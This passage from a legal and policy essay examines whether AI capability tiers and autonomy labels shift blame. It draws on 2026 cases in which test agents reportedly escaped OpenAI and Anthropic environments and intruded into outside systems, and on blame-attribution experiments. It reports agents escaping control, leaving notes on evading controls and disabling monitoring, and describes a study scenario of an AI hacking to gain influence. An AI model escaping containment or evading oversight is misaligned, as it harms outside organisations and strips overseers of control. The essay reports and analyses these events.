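OpenAI could answer that the clause covers large-scale internal deployment, whereas the agents were taking a test. According to the August 18 account, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. So even with a correct High rating and the stricter reading of the clause, OpenAI might not have had to monitor the test that went wrong.

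OpenAI has since asked California to close this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to amend SB 53 by "requiring monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for serious incidents. As worded, the duty would cover frontier models whatever tier the developer had given them. The proposal is relevant to other developers too, because Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had escaped test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations.

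### How the states made their case

On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman about the intrusion. The letter, which the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) published, doesn't mention High, Critical or any other tier. The attorneys general say that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and they build their case from what the company did and knew:

- OpenAI switched off protections that it uses in released products, without confirming that the test environment was secure.
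- It had warnings. One agent had reportedly left notes about how to escape the company's controls, and in earlier tests somebody or something had disconnected monitoring systems.
- It didn't know that its agents had escaped until after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

These are the elements of an ordinary argument about carelessness. A tier would have added little to it, because a warning about escaping agents is much closer to what happened than a general finding that a model is good at hacking. The letter also quotes Hugging Face's technical report, which counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. In the passages the attorneys general quote, Hugging Face describes what the agents did but does not classify the models.

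The tiers could still enter the case. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of material, including every policy meant to keep its evaluations safe. Those policies presumably include the Preparedness Framework.

They also demanded that OpenAI stop prompting its models to attempt advanced attacks in internal tests until it could show that it had the tests under control. That is a reasonable response to the incident, but OpenAI uses such tests to decide whether a model is High or Critical. A long halt would leave it, and everyone else, knowing less about the models it had already built.

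California went further, announcing a formal investigation of the incident in August and serving a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on November 16.

In the opening paragraphs of the complaint, the California Attorney General dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, deliberately removed their safeguards for the tests, and missed signs of trouble for weeks. He also alleges that it had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight. These paragraphs don't cite a tier either, although OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol would be useful evidence that it knew what the model could do.

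OpenAI's framework could still matter in this lawsuit. California's unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state base its claim on a violation of another statute, so Bonta could try to prove a breach of SB 53. The maximum penalty under the unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled. For 100,000 people, the maximum would then be $250 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

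The state also alleges a public nuisance, a claim that can make a defendant pay to remove a danger it has created. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This argument depends on what OpenAI did, regardless of its models' tier.

OpenAI's improvements since July will probably help its opponents less than they might expect. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which helps in weighing the burden of the precaution against the harm it could prevent. But American courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by showing that the defendant took better precautions afterward. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. A claimant can sometimes use the same evidence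 for another purpose, such as showing that monitoring was feasible if OpenAI denied it.

### Anthropic tells investors it has crossed a threshold

Anthropic brought a tier decision under securities law in November 2026, when it said in an amended S-1 that it had met the automated-research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It made this decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis.

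An S-1 is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Once the final version takes effect, investors who buy the shares can sue if it contains a material falsehood or an omission that makes it misleading. They usually don't have to prove that the company was careless or dishonest. Investors would find it much harder to sue over a blog post that made a false statement about a tier.

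Anthropic's statement is partly a forecast, and courts don't hold a company liable just because a sincere forecast turns out wrong. But under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, an opinion in such a filing can be misleading if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. The statute that protects many corporate forecasts from liability doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have good reason to care about the evidence behind the threshold decision and the difference between "expect" and "observed".

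This protects investors. Suppose an investor pays $10,000 for Anthropic shares, which fall to $6,000 after it emerges that the company had concealed how close it was to the threshold and that the resulting safety duties will delay its next model. She might recover up to $4,000. Someone injured by the same model would have no claim under securities law, but could quote the filing in a negligence case as Anthropic's admission of what it foresaw.

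Meeting the threshold also triggers the policy's rules for "highly capable" models, including outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. The duty to delay a model while Anthropic has a clear lead still depends on evidence about competitors that the company may not have.

### METR and the missing evidence

Five days before Anthropic filed the statement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

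That estimate comes close to the *observed* version of the threshold, which Anthropic said it was not relying on. The two positions are compatible, since models can improve twice as fast on well-specified tasks without AI progress as a whole doubling its pace. But the choice of version affects when Anthropic's extra duties began. If the doubling was already observable in the summer, they arguably began then. If the threshold rests on an expectation, they began when the company formed that expectation, which outsiders cannot check.

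Outsiders can't settle the disagreement from the published evidence either. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their research. That worry is legitimate, and it is strongest when a developer has crossed this threshold. METR could at least see the evidence and say that it disagreed, which no one outside OpenAI could do about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy.

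METR's October review of another part of the risk report makes the tier look more important. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited ability is the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason weakens once Anthropic has the more capable models it expects.

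### Private lawsuits and safety promises

People suing AI companies have often cited the companies' safety practices, but mostly not their capability tiers. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team to release GPT-4o and that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week. It quotes an employee who said, "We basically failed at the process." The complaint uses these allegations to argue that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous, and a rushed test supports that argument regardless of which tier the test produced.

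A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe relies on the company's classification of a user rather than a model. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human team reviewed and restored it the next day. If that is right, OpenAI had to decide what to do about a particular user it had flagged, which is much better evidence of foresight than a rating for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

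Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit seeking a court order that would make OpenAI follow safety standards it has publicly endorsed, including a promise to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research. This is an unusually direct attempt to turn voluntary statements into legal duties, which goes beyond using them as evidence. The court would have to find a legal basis for enforcing promises that OpenAI made to nobody in particular.

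Florida's lawsuit, filed in June, uses a published safety document to help identify which OpenAI company was in charge. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) bases its deception claim largely on advertising, such as posts telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It also has to explain why a Florida court has power over each of five OpenAI companies. For the nonprofit foundation, it cites the foundation's role in setting the organization's safety mission and publishing the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

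Tiers rarely appear in these complaints because most of the private suits concern suicide, delusions, stalking, drug advice or shootings, none of which OpenAI's tiers measure. The Hugging Face incident is the main exception, because the harm matched a category that the tiers do measure.

None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on how much weight a tier or a safety framework should carry as evidence. OpenAI's motions in the Tumbler Ridge cases mainly contest whether it owed the victims any duty, and if it wins on that point, the court may never consider the safety documents. Settlements would also leave the question open. For now, the complaints give only one side and show which arguments lawyers think are worth making, but not whether those arguments work.

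### The federal and European inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating the developers under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the inquiry as it escalated around the start of October. By mid-October, the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

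The FTC has not accused either company of breaking a promise attached to a tier. It could do so under existing law, because it has for years treated broken privacy promises as deception. A developer that advertised its framework to customers and then ignored it would be in a similar position. The FTC would still have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something they cared about, and few people read a developer's Preparedness Framework when choosing a chatbot.

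The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model that isn't yet on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the tests.

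If OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe when the tests took place, that argument should be weaker for Sol than for the unreleased model working alongside it. The exemption could then protect OpenAI's handling of the unreleased model, which was the more capable of the two. A Critical rating wouldn't change that, because the exemption depends on whether a model is on the market.

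## Experiments and surveys on whether levels shift blame

None of the 2026 cases has yet required a jury to consider a capability tier. But for about twenty years psychologists have asked people whom they blame when a machine fails, and many of their experiments vary how independent the machine is.

These experiments often mix two questions: whether people shift blame when a machine actually acts with less human control, and whether they shift it when only the machine's label changes. There is plenty of evidence on the first question but very little on the second. No published experiment appears to have changed only a capability tier or a numbered autonomy level while keeping everything else about the accident the same.

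### When the machine acts more independently

In an early experiment, *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) found that people working with a more autonomous robot blamed the robot more, and themselves and their co-workers less. Later work mostly agrees that people blame robots more when they are more autonomous. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes a study in which 164 people read about workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. They usually blamed the human if they read that the human was operating the robot, and were likely to blame the robot only if they believed it was autonomous. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) also found that people assigned more responsibility and punishment to autonomous machines than to supervised ones, even though they mostly thought the machines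 were unaware of what they were doing.

In one recent experiment, people held a human reviewer less responsible and the AI more responsible as the AI's role grew, though blaming one more doesn't have to mean blaming the other less. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, randomly assigned 300 adults to read one of three stories about a legal recommendation that had neglected mitigating evidence. The AI either organized documents, drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could change, or did most of the analysis while the reviewer checked for obvious procedural errors. Across the three stories, the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 4.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 3.2 to 4.8.

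These effects are large, but the participants were all aged 18 to 35 and lived in one city. Liu and Li also stress that the stories changed the AI's function, the reviewer's authority and the reviewer's chances to intervene all at once. Real autonomy levels also combine these three things, so the result is still relevant to them, but we can't tell from it which of the three mattered to people.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested something closer to a modern AI agent. About 160 people in the UK and the US each read one of three stories in which an agent hacked into bank accounts. In the first, the user told the agent to hack them. In the second, the user only told it to make money, and the agent chose to do it by hacking. In the third, the agent also chose the goal, because it had decided that money would increase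 its influence. On a 100-point scale, average blame across the three stories, in order, was 87, 50 and 49 for the user and 47, 74 and 73 for the AI.

Carro and Lagnado attribute this pattern partly to autonomy. But the user in the first story is a criminal, which is a strong reason to blame the user however autonomous the agent is. From the second story to the third, the agent becomes much more autonomous, the user stays innocent, and blame hardly changes. People seem to have responded mainly to what the user asked for.

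### Two drivers, two mistakes

The best-known experiments on shared control concern cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

In some stories the main driver was steering safely until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. People overwhelmingly blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, human or machine. In other stories both drivers failed to steer away, and people blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, though the size of the difference varied widely.

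| Study | Participants in the shared-control comparison | Material | Extra blame for the human (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

(The first three studies combined ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death.)

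The last study is the best guide to what American jurors might think, and its gap is only 2.6 points. It repeated the fourth study, which found a gap of 10.7 points, so the newspaper format can't explain the drop. The tendency to blame the human seems real, but it is probably weaker among the general public than in the early studies.

Awad and colleagues also found that people blamed the machine less when a human partner was also at fault. In the second study, a car driving entirely by itself got a rating of 76 for failing to avoid the pedestrian. The rating fell to 60 when a human supervisor also failed to act, although the car had made the same mistake. These ratings combine answers about the car with answers about its manufacturer, so they can't show whether people were excusing the car or the company.

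*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an office. Across four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. It wasn't clear which member was at fault. People rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale if the other member was an AI than if it was another human, even when they had to imagine being the person they were rating.

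In one of the experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues attributed this to a belief that the AI had less autonomy. They measured that belief but did not vary the AI's actual autonomy, and they did not preregister the studies. If their explanation is right, a label that makes an AI sound more autonomous might reduce blame for the person involved.

### Why some studies blame the supervisor and others the company

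*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports, from a review of earlier work, that people blame the manufacturer when a fully autonomous vehicle crashes but the driver when a partially automated one does.

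The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared a car driving itself with a human driving a car, while Awad and colleagues compared two drivers sharing one car. Someone could expect more of a self-driving car than of a human driver and still, without contradiction, think that a human supervisor who let the car hit someone was more to blame than the car.

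The order of the errors explains very little. In four of the five studies by Awad and colleagues, having the last chance to act changed a driver's rating by less than two points when both drivers had erred. In the other study it lowered the rating by about seven points, the opposite of what you would expect if people blamed whoever had the last chance.

It matters much more whether both parties made a mistake. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, covering driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether it was human or machine, and the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. The humans and machines in these stories acted independently, which may be why people did not place extra blame on the humans.

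The power to intervene seems to explain blame best, but only if people are treated as having that power even when they are less able to use it, which is rather unfair. Beckers and colleagues gave 250 people stories in which a partially automated car suddenly asked its driver to take over, the driver failed to act and the car crashed. Depending on the story, the driver was paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming. Participants understood that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but didn't blame them any less. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points and the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver.

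Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people assigned more responsibility to a human who could theoretically have taken control from an AI, even if the human had no time to do it. In studies that Beckers and colleagues review, people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its maker when a car had no steering wheel, pedals or override button.

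People seem to care much more about whether a control existed than about whether anyone could have used it. If the same is true of AI agents, many jurors would blame the clerk with 72 seconds per payment, leaving her in Elish's moral crumple zone. They might even blame an observer at level 5 for not reaching the off switch.

The results also depend on whom participants can blame, and an experiment that never mentions a company can't show whether people would blame it. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had neglected to run security tests, people rated the user less responsible for the hacking but rated the AI about the same.

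*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey in which respondents blamed the surgeon when the surgeon was controlling the robot and the manufacturer when the robot had a technical fault. Respondents reached no clear majority on autonomous robots, although the surgeon was still the most common choice.

### What a label does by itself

Dawtry and Callan (2023) come closest to testing labels in *Hazardous machinery*. They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents in settings such as factories and hospitals. In one, a metal rod impaled a worker who was repairing a conveyor belt. They called the equipment an "autonomous robot" half the time and a "machine" the other half, and kept the accounts otherwise identical.

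In a study of 145 participants, the word "robot" raised blame for the equipment by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. In a second study, of 143 people, the increase was 0.35. Blame for the manager in charge of safety rose by only 0.03 points in the first study, which is indistinguishable from zero. Plausible values ranged from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.15, so any effect on the manager was probably very small.

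In a third study, Dawtry and Callan varied the described abilities of a military robot, including how much human oversight it needed. The 282 participants blamed the robot more for killing a civilian when it was described as more sophisticated, but their blame for its operator and the commanding officer hardly changed.

These results count against the idea that an impressive label reduces the blame placed on humans, but they don't settle it. The accounts included almost nothing about what the equipment could do, so people may have assumed that an "autonomous robot" worked more independently than a "machine". If so, the label changed their understanding of the facts. Dawtry and Callan also didn't ask about the manufacturer. Finally, "autonomous robot" is an ordinary description, whereas "High" or "Level 4" is a rating that somebody assigned.

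Carro and Lagnado have some evidence that describing an AI system differently can change how much people blame its user. In one study they split the hacking agent into two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user gave the same innocent instruction as before, but average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. Participants were recruited for two separate studies rather than randomly assigned to the two descriptions, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop.

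### Names that change what drivers do

A label can also affect blame indirectly, by changing how people behave before anything goes wrong. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, all of which required the driver to supervise. The survey gave drivers only the systems' names. About 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or less for each of the other names, which included "ProPilot Assist" and "Super Cruise".

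Some of this difference may come from Tesla's reputation, since many respondents would have known who made Autopilot. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by the American motoring association, avoided that problem in 2020 by inventing two names for one system, "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist". Drivers who heard the first name expected more of the system and were more willing to eat or use a phone while it was on. But the foundation had also stressed the system's abilities to the AutonoDrive group and its limits to the DriveAssist group, so the name alone can't explain the difference.

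Both studies measured what people believed or said they would do, not how they drove. They still support the California regulators' worry about misleading names, and they show why a label could matter in court even if jurors ignored it. If a driver looks away because of the name and the car crashes, the driver has been careless, but the company that chose the name has contributed to that carelessness.

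### Mock jurors

A court can't make an AI pay, but most of these experiments leave out that constraint. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, including one in which a system deleted a business's data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They then learned that an AI isn't a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

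About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to a system that had deleted data "without checking with anyone first", and none to the company that deployed it.

When the AI was removed from the division of blame, the deployer often did not inherit its share. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants began by assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole 15% to the deployer. Another cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the loss were $200,000 and the court reduced the victim's compensation in proportion to fault, this last change would lower the compensation from $180,000 to $150,000.

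In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. Many of those participants may have scaled up everyone else's share proportionally. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this and found that in 26 of 95 judgments, the victim or the user still received more blame than proportional scaling would have given them.

The study has no comparison group that divided the fault twice without learning about the AI's legal status, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. It also didn't vary the AI's autonomy. Still, it points to a risk that if a label encourages jurors to blame the machine, as Dawtry and Callan's results suggest it might, the person harmed could end up bearing part of the machine's share of the fault.

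Experiments on medical AI vary the doctor's decision instead of the AI's autonomy. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient was then harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues write that American evidence shows jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting such advice. They add that some legal systems rely on court-appointed experts to determine liability, and experts may judge differently from jurors.

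### An experiment on tier labels

The attack on the bottling plant would work well as a test of AI tiers. Every participant would read the same description of the attack, including the missing account monitoring, along with the same test results and list of promised safeguards. Only the tier label would differ, and the researchers would assign it at random.

Testing whether a tier shifts blame is difficult because a tier normally carries information. If one group read that the model was "High" and another that it was not, the first group would reasonably conclude that the model was more dangerous or that the developer had promised more. To avoid this, both groups could read the same definition, "models that can help a beginner attack industrial equipment", but the first would read that the developer calls this Tier 2 of five, and the second that the developer calls it Tier 4. A third group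 would read the definition with no tier.

Participants would divide fault among the developer, the plant's owner and the criminal. They should also answer separate questions about whose job it was to prevent the attack, who caused it, who should pay and who owes the worker an explanation. A tier might change people's view of whose job it was to prevent the attack without changing their view of who should pay. Liu and Li averaged several such judgments into one score, and Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility broadly.

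The experiment would need to be fairly large. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, each of two groups would need about 390 people to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a difference as small as the 2.6 points in Awad and colleagues' national sample would take about 1,450 people in each group.

A higher tier might increase the developer's share of the blame by suggesting that the company knew about the danger, or reduce it by suggesting that the company takes its risks seriously. The researchers should therefore ask participants what they thought the tier meant, but only after participants have assigned blame, so that the question doesn't draw attention to the label.

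Two additions would make the results much more useful. Researchers could repeat the experiment without the definition and test results, because a juror may hear "Tier 4" long before hearing what it means. If the number affected blame only in that version, people would be using it to guess at missing facts, and a clear explanation in court could correct those guesses. Researchers could also change a fact of the case for some participants, such as whether the developer had installed the monitoring. That would show whether a label shifts blame nearly as much as the developer's conduct does.

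The same design could test whether autonomy levels shift blame. All participants would read about the clerk's $2 million payment, but the agent would be called "Level 2" for some and "Level 4" for others. Judges and lawyers should take part as well as the public, and some participants should discuss the case in groups, as jurors do.
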